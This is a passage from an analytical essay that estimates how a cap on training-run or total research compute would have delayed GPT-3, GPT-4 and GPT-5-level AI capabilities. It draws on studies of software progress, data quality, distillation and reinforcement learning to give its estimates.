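growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

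where C is training compute and γ is the percentage rise in time horizon for each 1% rise in compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of all research compute, C and E grow at the same rate. Substituting the result for A gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Both time horizon and research compute have grown at steady rates, so the team infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of time horizon, lengthening its doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

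### How well the evidence supports the model

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against compute, with logarithmic axes, should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope. They inferred most time horizons from benchmark scores, but also measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

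A single slope explained 91% of the variation within groups across 30 data points, though the lines flattened for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters changed with size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. The estimated slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long. With this slope, the team estimate that software progress has been about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rate but with a range of roughly 2- to 37-fold.

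The test supports the link between effective compute and capability. It can't show that experiments drive software progress, because it holds methods fixed within each family. The historical trends can't show this either, because time horizon and compute would both have grown steadily even if methods had improved threefold a year regardless of compute. The proportional slowdown therefore rests on the assumption that experiments drive software progress.

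In an appendix, the team relax the assumption by including researchers as an input. They give researchers about two thirds of the weight in producing ideas and experiments about one third, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

The difference is larger for software progress alone, because most of the 45% comes directly from smaller training runs. With compute growing fivefold a year and staff 1.6-fold, compute accounts for a little over 60% of software progress under the same weights, and hiring accounts for the rest. On these figures, a cap on experiments would have removed much of the growth in efficiency, but less than in proportion to the cut in compute growth.

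The appendix also assumes that extra researchers can make up for missing experiments fairly easily. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which researchers and experiments replace each other less well. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold at today's level of compute. If researchers and experimental compute carry equal weight, a thousandfold cut in experimental compute would slow progress about 100-fold under that formula, compared with about 30-fold under the appendix's assumption. Nobody has a good estimate of which is closer to the truth, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the strength of compute bottlenecks among the big open problems.

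### The dates if discovery depends on compute

In the dependent case, the general rule gives the raw-compute dates, January 2032 for GPT-3 and February 2038 for GPT-4. These dates are the same for any rate of software progress. If methods in fact improved faster, they contributed more to the original models, but developers would also have lost more of that progress under the cap.

An intermediate case is more plausible. Suppose half of software progress depends on compute and the other half comes from researchers' ideas, which continue at the same pace. For GPT-4, the cap cuts compute growth to 41% of its historical rate, so software progress falls to 71% of its historical rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41). Efficiency historically tripled each year, so under the cap it doubles 1.12 times a year. Compute doubles once a year, which brings the total to 2.12 doublings a year. Matching GPT-4 takes 42 doublings,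 or 19.8 years, which moves its arrival to July 2032. The same calculation puts GPT-3 in September 2027.

The table gives the dates for other shares under a cap of one doubling a year, starting from AlexNet. It also covers twofold software progress, which is the more plausible pace for small runs.

| Share that depends on compute | GPT-3, threefold | GPT-4, threefold | GPT-3, twofold | GPT-4, twofold |
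|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent case) | December 2024 | December 2028 | March 2026 | September 2030 |
| A quarter | March 2026 | August 2030 | May 2027 | February 2032 |
| Half | September 2027 | July 2032 | August 2028 | October 2033 |
| Three quarters | August 2029 | January 2035 | March 2030 | October 2035 |
| All (dependent case) | January 2032 | February 2038 | January 2032 | February 2038 |

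The share affects the dates more than the rate of software progress does. At the threefold rate, raising the share from none to half delays GPT-4 by three and a half years, and raising it from half to all adds another five and a half years. The OpenAI figures imply a share of about 60%, which puts GPT-3 around the middle of 2028 and GPT-4 around the second half of 2033.

### Why the type of cap matters

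A cap on total compute restricts experiments directly, because if the combined compute for research and training can only double each year, experiments can't keep growing at their historical rate unless final training runs shrink. Developers could instead spend a larger share of compute on the final run. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their forecasts that final training takes about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Raising that to half would make the largest run five times bigger, equal to 2.3 years of growth at one doubling a year. But a developer could do that only once, and it would leave much less compute for finding new methods. Hiring and better-chosen experiments would partly make up for the lost compute, so a total-compute cap would probably have slowed the discovery of new methods somewhat less than in the fully dependent case.

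Under a run cap, experimental compute could have kept growing as fast as developers were willing to pay for it. In Whitfill's equation, software progress depends on E, the compute used for experiments, and not on the size of the final run. So even a model in which compute drives discovery gives a result close to the independent case for a run cap. The main reservation is that the cap would also have limited the size of each experiment. Researchers may not learn as much from a thousand small runs as from a few large ones, and the amount of compute used in the Chinchilla study suggests that some discoveries require larger experiments. The result under a run cap therefore seems likely to fall between the first and third rows of the table, probably nearer the first.

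### Investment and hiring

A run cap could still have slowed experiments indirectly by making AI less attractive to investors, but the evidence for this is thin, and how investors would have responded is conjecture. Whitfill's team say that compute and hiring probably follow the same underlying investment, but they offer this as a plausible assumption and don't test it.

Weaker models would presumably have earned less revenue, leaving less money for chips and salaries. Companies would also have found it harder to stay ahead when any competitor with eight A100s could match their largest training run. Both effects would have reduced spending on research. If this lower spending had slowed software progress from threefold to twofold a year from 2012 onwards, GPT-3 would have arrived in June 2028 and GPT-4 in September 2033. These dates are about as late as they would be if 60% of software progress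 depended on compute.

A cap could also have increased spending on research into new methods. Without the option of larger runs, companies would have had to improve their models mainly through better methods, and they might have spent the money they saved on researchers and experiments. Cheap training would also have let many more university groups work at the frontier. These effects would have been strongest in the early years, when a few graphics cards were enough for a competitive experiment. Large commercial investment came later and depended more on what the models could do, so losing it would probably have delayed GPT-4 more than GPT-3.

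## How much came from better data, and would a cap have left it untouched?

The evidence on scale and discovery from Gundlach's team and Barnett is almost entirely about methods, not training data. If most of the progress came from better data, a cap might have slowed it less than those studies suggest, because collecting and cleaning text takes little computing power. But a cap might also have slowed it more, because developers now use large models to write and grade training text, and nobody could have trained those models under the cap.

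### Millidge's argument and the replies

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the newer model's methods and data should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs aren't very different. Epoch AI raises this puzzle in its newsletter and points to an answer from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who proposed in 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is actually better data.

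Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, an older model from Meta, even though their designs and training set-ups are almost the same. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to what benchmarks test. Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure text such as old forum posts, which benchmarks don't cover.

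The example doesn't isolate the effect of text quality, because a model that reads more text also uses more compute. Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. These figures are suggestive at best, and Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience in the field, not detailed evidence.

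A LessWrong reader objected, citing the first version of the paper by Gundlach's team, in which methods explained all but about a factor of three of the 22,000-fold gain. That leaves little for data. But the figure is based on loss, and the reader conceded that better data should matter more for what models can do. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the team had never claimed that data explains the remaining factor of three.

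If a developer adds thousands of worked mathematics problems to the training text, the model will do better on mathematics exams but hardly any better at predicting Wikipedia. This kind of progress therefore has little effect on estimated arrival dates under the cap if they are based on equal loss rather than equal test scores.

### An experiment with old and new data

Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and his co-author Han published almost exactly this experiment.

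For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a public model recipe (design, optimiser and settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, Ultra-FineWeb, has about a trillion English tokens that an automatic filter selected from a much larger web crawl.

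They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, adjusting the balance between model size and amount of text each time. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. To calculate a gain, they took a score that the 2019 baseline had reached and found the smallest run with newer ingredients that matched it.

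At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold over the six years, or 1.51-fold a year, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. Changing both cut it 1.57-fold a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. That compounds to about 15-fold over the six years, which is barely more than newer data achieved alone and about a third of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, but the compute savings clearly overlap.

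Some of the results are noisy. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks test ordinary English. Patel and Han also think their error range understates the uncertainty about recipes, because they could try only a limited number of training settings.

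Their main caveat is that the experiment undervalues recipes, because in their view better recipes mattered most for making very large runs possible at all, by keeping training stable and spreading it over thousands of chips. That caveat matters much less under a cap, where a few chips could complete the largest run. The experiment's small scale is also less of a weakness here than it would be in a forecast of frontier models. The AlexNet cap passes 10¹⁹ FLOP in February 2017, so it would have allowed every run in the experiment from then on. By September 2026, though, it would have allowed runs nearly 800 times larger.

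Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less as models grow, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it many times, which they say does more harm than using a larger collection of lower quality. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) partly contradicts this, reporting that ten passes over a strictly filtered collection can beat one pass over the source collection, which is ten times larger. A capped developer would hardly need to repeat text anyway. Training a model with 5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would use the whole compute allowance for December 2026, and FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered collection from 2024, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

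### A larger role for methods

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's team, finds a larger contribution from methods. It analyses a competition to train a network of at most about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The entrants all use the same text, so their gains come entirely from methods. Progress from 2019 to 2026 works out at about 1.6-fold a year, compared with Patel and Han's 1.24-fold for recipes. Almost all the gain since the competition began came from using fewer operations rather than running them faster, so it counts as software progress. But entrants tune everything for one small model and one target, and the competition's founder doesn't expect all the tricks to work at larger sizes.

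The post also gives reasons to doubt that text quality mattered most. Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. He believes OpenAI used about 100 billion. For the smallest GPT-2, the saving in tokens was about tenfold. But OpenAI probably trained on the same text about ten times, so a larger collection of the same quality would have saved much of that training. The post puts the gain from quality alone at 2- to 4-fold. Including data and how developers used it raises the estimate of total progress to about 2.2-fold a year.

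Applying the general rule to these rates gives arrival dates if training compute had been capped at one doubling a year from AlexNet onward. This assumes that progress would have continued at the same pace under the cap.

| Progress included | Yearly fall in compute needed | GPT-3-level | GPT-4-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 1.24-fold | April 2029 | August 2034 |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 1.57-fold | June 2027 | April 2032 |
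| Speed competition, with data added | 2.2-fold | November 2025 | March 2030 |

By Patel and Han's figures, losing all progress in data would have delayed GPT-3 and GPT-4 by about two years each. A cap would not have removed all of that progress, because much of it came from web crawls and simple filters, which don't need a large model.

### Web pages and filters

FineWeb, the source of FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's builders first extracted text from archived web pages and used a blocklist to remove adult sites. A small classifier kept the pages that were probably English. Simple rules then removed repetitive or badly formed pages, and another program deleted near-duplicates. A cap on training runs would not have affected any of these steps.

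A cap might have weakened the reasons for working on better data, since nobody under it could have trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. But a large crawl would still be useful as a pool to choose from. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb, so selecting 300 billion tokens at the same rate would take a pool of about 3.5 trillion.

Builders also have to find out which filters work, usually by training small models on the filtered text. A common test trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. This takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the cap would have allowed from January 2023. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that adds the new text near the end of a model's training. This cuts each trial from 1,200 chip-hours to 110, but it needs a base model that has already read 1.1 trillion tokens, which the cap would not have allowed until July 2026. The cap would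 have allowed smaller tests much earlier, but they can mislead. For example, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scores higher on HellaSwag than one trained on FineWeb after 8 billion tokens, but lower after 380 billion.

### Filters that learn from large models

Building FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages, depended on a large model for one step. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller classifier trained on those scores then filtered the whole collection. A model trained on the filtered pages matched the MMLU score of one trained on a rival web collection, while using almost ten times fewer tokens.

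No capped developer could have used Llama 3 to score web pages. Training a network of that size on only as much text as GPT-3 was trained on would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which the AlexNet cap doesn't allow until October 2030. But people could have scored the pages instead. At a minute a page, 460,000 pages would take about 7,700 hours, or a year's work for four people. Any serious developer could easily have afforded that, though the scores might have been less consistent than the model's.

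A filter can also learn from text that people have already selected. The filter behind DCLM, another open collection, learned partly from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and partly from OpenHermes, a set of instructions with answers. In *Quality Classifier Comparison*, a set of test runs with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, extra Reddit posts helped more than extra OpenHermes data. Filters that learned from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave the best results for predicting text, with Wikipedia close behind. These are informal tests, but they suggest that a capped developer could have got much of the benefit without a large model.

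Ultra-FineWeb's filter was trained on pages that language models had rated highly, AI-written educational text, real textbooks and selected web pages. Running the filter takes little compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that 80 ordinary processors could sort 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours. So the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured includes some help from large models, but that help probably wasn't essential. Patel and Han didn't test AI-written training text.

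### Distillation and synthetic text

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

If BERT took 100 units of compute to train, DistilBERT took 3. The usual calculation treats this as a 33-fold efficiency gain, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, the teacher. A developer starting from nothing needs 103 units. Later developers do save compute, but the first model at a given level still needs the full amount. Under a run cap, a developer could train a teacher at the limit and then use little compute to make small copies of it, but this wouldn't get anyone to GPT-3's level sooner.

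Microsoft's Phi models are a harder case because the student model learns from text that a teacher model wrote instead of directly imitating the teacher's predictions. An early Phi model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained largely on synthetic and curated text. It reasons about as well as models several times its size but still makes things up, according to the summary in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026). If "several" means five, and the larger models were trained on the same amount of text, the Phi model needed a fifth of their training compute.

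Under the AlexNet cap, a developer could have trained a model of that size on about 280 billion tokens by December 2024, but no one could have trained the kind of large model that can write a good textbook on request. Much of today's post-training also depends on large models that the cap would have ruled out. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, for example, learned to solve competition mathematics by training on the written reasoning of a larger model.

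Other kinds of synthetic text don't need such a capable model. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes methods in which small models rewrite existing web pages as questions and answers or as clearer explanations. The knowledge is already on the page, so the model only has to rephrase it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares text from several generators with ordinary DCLM text. Training on text from Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, raised scores on the science exam ARC by about 40% and on MMLU by about 12%. Scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell by nearly a fifth.

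A capped developer could have trained a generator of that size on up to 1.5 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. A cap on training runs would not have limited how much text the generator then wrote. It's unclear how well such a generator would work if it had never learned from a larger model itself.

Distillation probably inflates some of the fastest estimates of software progress, but it can't explain all of them. Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

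### What runs of the permitted size achieve today

The AlexNet cap allows 10²¹ FLOP from late 2023 and nearly 10²² by the end of 2026. Models that use this much compute are easy to train now, so researchers can directly test the claim that one of them could match GPT-3.

Wang and colleagues compared text collections by training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of each. Each run took about 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the cap would have permitted from June 2023. Unlike the other two collections, FineWeb was filtered without a large model. The last column gives GPT-3's published scores.

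| Test (% correct) | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, simple science questions | 59 | 70 | 71 | 69 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 25 | 35 | 36 | 51 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 29 | 32 | 32 | 44 |
| PIQA, everyday physical knowledge | 73 | 72 | 74 | 81 |
| Winogrande, what a pronoun refers to | 56 | 56 | 56 | 70 |

The scoring rules differ somewhat (GPT-3 saw example questions before taking MMLU, for instance), so only large gaps are informative. With the better data, a model trained with about 1/400 of GPT-3's compute matches it on simple science questions. It is far behind on everything else, and it has learned little on Winogrande, where guessing gets 50%. Better filtering added about ten points on both science tests and almost nothing on PIQA or Winogrande. This fits Millidge's view that much of the progress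 in data consists of making the training text more like the tests.

The comparison is also a rough test of the threefold rate. Wang's team published in May 2025, five years after GPT-3. If the compute needed to match GPT-3 had fallen threefold each year, it would by then have been 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than twice what these runs used, so they should have come close. If it had halved each year, it would have been 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twelve times what they used, so they should have fallen well short. The scores fit the twofold rate better. However, they come from a run designed to compare datasets, and a developer trying to beat GPT-3 would have chosen a better mixture of text and tuned the model harder.

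The result for GPT-2 is similar, at a smaller scale. The first nanochat run to beat GPT-2 used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the cap would have allowed from April 2019, two months after GPT-2 came out. If GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, it took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the compute needed fell about 21-fold in seven years, or 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2 made over its training data, and an error of a factor of three either way would put the yearly fall between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy lists FineWeb-Edu among the sources of the gain, so even this model depended partly on Llama 3. A later entry cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 just by switching to another dataset.

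Other small models rely more heavily on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a synthetic collection built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. At equal compute, models trained on it beat models trained on filtered web text. This gain would have been available under a cap only if models small enough to be permitted could have written the collection.

### An experiment that would settle it

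A clean test would use the best current methods, a training run within the cap, and no text or labels from larger models. Researchers would use web pages from before chatbots became common, since newer crawls contain AI-written text. They would filter the pages with simple rules and a classifier trained on human ratings. They could train models at, say, 10²¹, 3 × 10²¹ and 9 × 10²¹ FLOP and compare them with GPT-3 on both loss and test scores.

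Two more versions would isolate the contribution of large models. One would train on text that today's best models had written or selected. The other would use synthetic text only from a generator trained within the cap. This second version would also address whether it's better to expand a small, good collection with synthetic text or to train on it several times, which Patel and Han leave open.

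Money is no obstacle, because at the price per operation of Karpathy's $73 run, a run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would cost about $15,000. If the largest clean model matched GPT-3, the cap would have delayed that level of capability until the end of 2026 at the latest, assuming researchers had still found today's methods. If matching GPT-3 took four times as much compute, the cap wouldn't allow the run until the end of 2028 unless methods improved.

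## How much would a cap have slowed progress since GPT-4?

A cap that started with AlexNet would still forbid a training run of GPT-3's size today. The same rule would be much looser if it started with GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. The limit would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 2.4 × 10²⁶ in September 2026. Fivefold yearly growth, the rate Epoch AI measured for the largest language models, would have brought the biggest run to about 10²⁷ FLOP by the time of GPT-5. Even so, most of the leading models of those years would have been within the cap.

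### Models above and below the limit

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a compute figure for 25 of its 33 entries. Only Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 exceeded the limit when they came out. The table adds GPT-4.5, which is also on the list, and Grok 4, which came later.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Limit at the time (FLOP) | First permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
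| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | June 2024 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | August 2027 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | on release |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | January 2026 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | October 2027 |

Only xAI's two Grok models are clearly over the limit. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, with the limit in the middle.

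The GPT-4.5 figure is doubtful too. Epoch AI guesses in its newsletter that OpenAI spent around $200 million pre-training the model, and a note puts the cost of training only slightly below Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at $490 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is two and a half times the limit, so OpenAI would have had to wait until June 2026.

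There is no figure for GPT-5's training compute, but Epoch AI judges that it was very likely lower than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 would fall well under the cap if GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but could be above or below it if GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI also says that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which is better evidence. By August 2025, the cap would have allowed 5.3 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-5 would therefore probably have been within the cap, though a factor-of-two error could change that.

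Nobody can make the same check for the closed frontier models of 2026, because Epoch AI has not published estimates of their training compute. Its September 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. In 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but it has no published estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. From past trends, Epoch AI expected around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The cap allows runs of that size from June 2025, so some of these models could also comply with it.

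### Gains that didn't need larger pre-training

Models improved greatly over this period, while most of the best ones stayed close to GPT-4 in training compute. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so people call them reasoning models. Writing these steps takes extra compute every time someone uses the model, but this doesn't count as training compute. Developers also gave models tools, such as web search and software for running code.

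According to Epoch AI, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training until around September 2024. New post-training techniques then let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using the new techniques matches an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, and the gain varies by benchmark. Under a cap of one doubling a year, compute takes 3.3 years to grow tenfold, so a capped developer would have gained the equivalent of more than three years' growth while using almost none of the compute the cap allowed.

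*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, attributes most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 to better algorithms. It argues that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods in May 2025 wouldn't have been much worse than o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. It estimates software progress at about 4.5-fold a year on the tasks people care about, such as programming, though by its own account this figure comes from eyeballing the gains. According to the post, scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work in steps and use tools, had added very little to general programming ability by then.

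### Would a cap count reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning should count toward the cap under the definition of training compute used here, because it changes the model's parameters and the attempts the model learns from are part of the run. But a cap that counted it would hardly have mattered at first. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total from 101 to 110, which is six weeks' growth at one doubling a year. Raising it to 100 brings the total to 200, which takes about ten more months. Raising it to 1,000 brings the total to 1,100, which takes another two and a half years.

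Developers quickly got through the early increases in reinforcement learning that took little compute. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI cites an estimate that such compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought this growth couldn't last much more than another year, because post-training would soon make up a large part of the whole budget.

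Redwood Research guesses that o3's reinforcement learning already took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pre-training, and that developers had enough hardware for about 30 times more. Thirty times GPT-4's compute is 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the cap wouldn't allow until February 2028. Reinforcement learning performs somewhat fewer operations than pre-training in the same chip time, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently, so a cap on FLOP would restrict it less than a cap on chip-hours. Still, a developer at the limit would eventually have had to choose between a larger base model and more reinforcement learning for a smaller one.

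A cap would also have a loophole if a small model's total left out the compute used for a larger model that wrote its training data, and Epoch AI asks whether that compute should be included. A developer could train a teacher model at the limit, have it generate worked solutions for months as ordinary use, and train a second model on them, also at the limit.

### What the capability record shows

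AI capabilities kept improving at least as fast after the growth in training runs slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on it grew almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the previous two, with the speedup beginning in April 2024. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

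Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index in November 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But a point on the index doesn't correspond directly to an amount of useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index by then, but none of the six met the institute's standard for employees.

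These years are close to a natural experiment on the effect of a cap, and progress sped up during them. The training compute of most leading models grew less than threefold in two and a half years, or less than 1.6-fold a year, which is slower than the cap would have allowed. The hardware behind those models grew much faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to about 1.7 million. A cap on training runs would have produced roughly this pattern, with modest final runs and a great deal of computing power for everything else.

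The comparison is imperfect because the developers kept their runs small by choice and could see from GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 what larger runs achieved. Reinforcement learning compute also started very low, and developers can raise it from 1% of pre-training compute to parity only once. The record is therefore good evidence about the effect of a run cap up to 2025, but much weaker evidence about one in 2026 and after.

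### GPT-5's level under two kinds of cap

The answer is very different for a cap on total compute. If task length grows in proportion to the growth of research compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the delay depends only on the time between two models and on the actual and capped growth rates. GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. If compute grew fivefold a year, it doubled 2.32 times a year, or about 5.6 times between the two releases. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take 5.6 years, so the task length METR measured for GPT-5 would arrive in October 2028 instead of August 2025. With fourfold growth, which is closer to the growth of OpenAI's own hardware, it would arrive at the end of 2027.

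In the same model, a run cap slows only the growth of training compute. Software progress keeps its historical pace because the cap doesn't limit the growth of experiments.

| What the cap limits | Assumptions | GPT-5's level arrives |
|---|---|---|
| All research compute | Compute had grown fivefold a year | October 2028 |
| All research compute | Fivefold, with hiring unaffected | end of 2027 |
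| Single runs | Fivefold, software progress threefold | October 2026 |
| Single runs | Redwood Research's rates (3.5-fold and 4.5-fold) | March 2026 |
| Single runs | GPT-5's actual run was within the limit | August 2025 |

The second row uses the team's weights for researchers and experiments and their figure for the growth of OpenAI's staff. The third and fourth rows probably overstate the delay, because they are calculated as if GPT-5 had followed the trend in training compute. With fivefold growth a year, GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP, but it used less compute than GPT-4.5. The last row is based on the models developers actually trained, so it deserves the most weight for a cap on training runs, as long as GPT-5 did fit under the cap.

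The 2028 date is uncertain because it assumes that progress slows as soon as compute does. Whitfill's team think the adjustment takes months, while Redwood Research guesses that AI progress lags a slowdown in compute by two or three years. If progress had kept its old pace for two years and then slowed in proportion to compute, GPT-5's level would have arrived in February 2026. With a three-year lag, it would have arrived when it actually did. Neither estimate of the lag has much evidence behind it, and the choice between them changes the arrival date by more than two years.

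A total-compute cap would certainly have forced OpenAI to do less research. OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and two doublings would have brought that to 412,000 by the end of 2025. Its actual fleet was four times that, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of its 2025 compute went to research and training. Even if OpenAI had used its whole 2023 fleet for research, which it didn't, the cap would have cut its research compute by more than half.

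The delay also grows with the level of capability. In the proportional model with fivefold growth, each year of actual progress since GPT-4 takes 2.3 years under the cap, so models would not have reached their September 2026 task length until 2031. Whitfill's team find the same pattern when they apply the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and those that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years late.

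### Where the hardware would have gone

If each training run's compute had been capped, developers would have owned or rented far more chips than any one permitted run needed. The limit would have been 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2025. OpenAI's whole fleet could have finished a run at that limit in under two days, based on Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI was already using most of its compute for experiments in 2024, and relatively little for final training runs or serving customers. In 2025 about half went to running finished models for around a billion users. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

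Even without a cap, developers had reasons to hold back from very large runs. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more testing and more training tasks than OpenAI could manage at the time.

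A cap on the size of training runs would probably first have led to even more experiments, wider use of finished models, and longer reasoning for each question. All three increased anyway without a cap, and all three add to capability. Experiments find better methods, for example, and longer reasoning gets better answers from a model of fixed size.

Some of the hardware might never have been built, since investors paid for it partly in the hope of larger models. But customer demand was growing quickly, and the frontier developers weren't the only buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A large stock of chips would therefore have existed under almost any cap on training runs.

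### The jump when a cap ends

A common objection to caps is that if hardware keeps accumulating while the largest permitted training run grows slowly, whoever first ignores the cap, or the whole industry when it lapses, can jump to a far larger model at once. People call the unused capacity a compute overhang.

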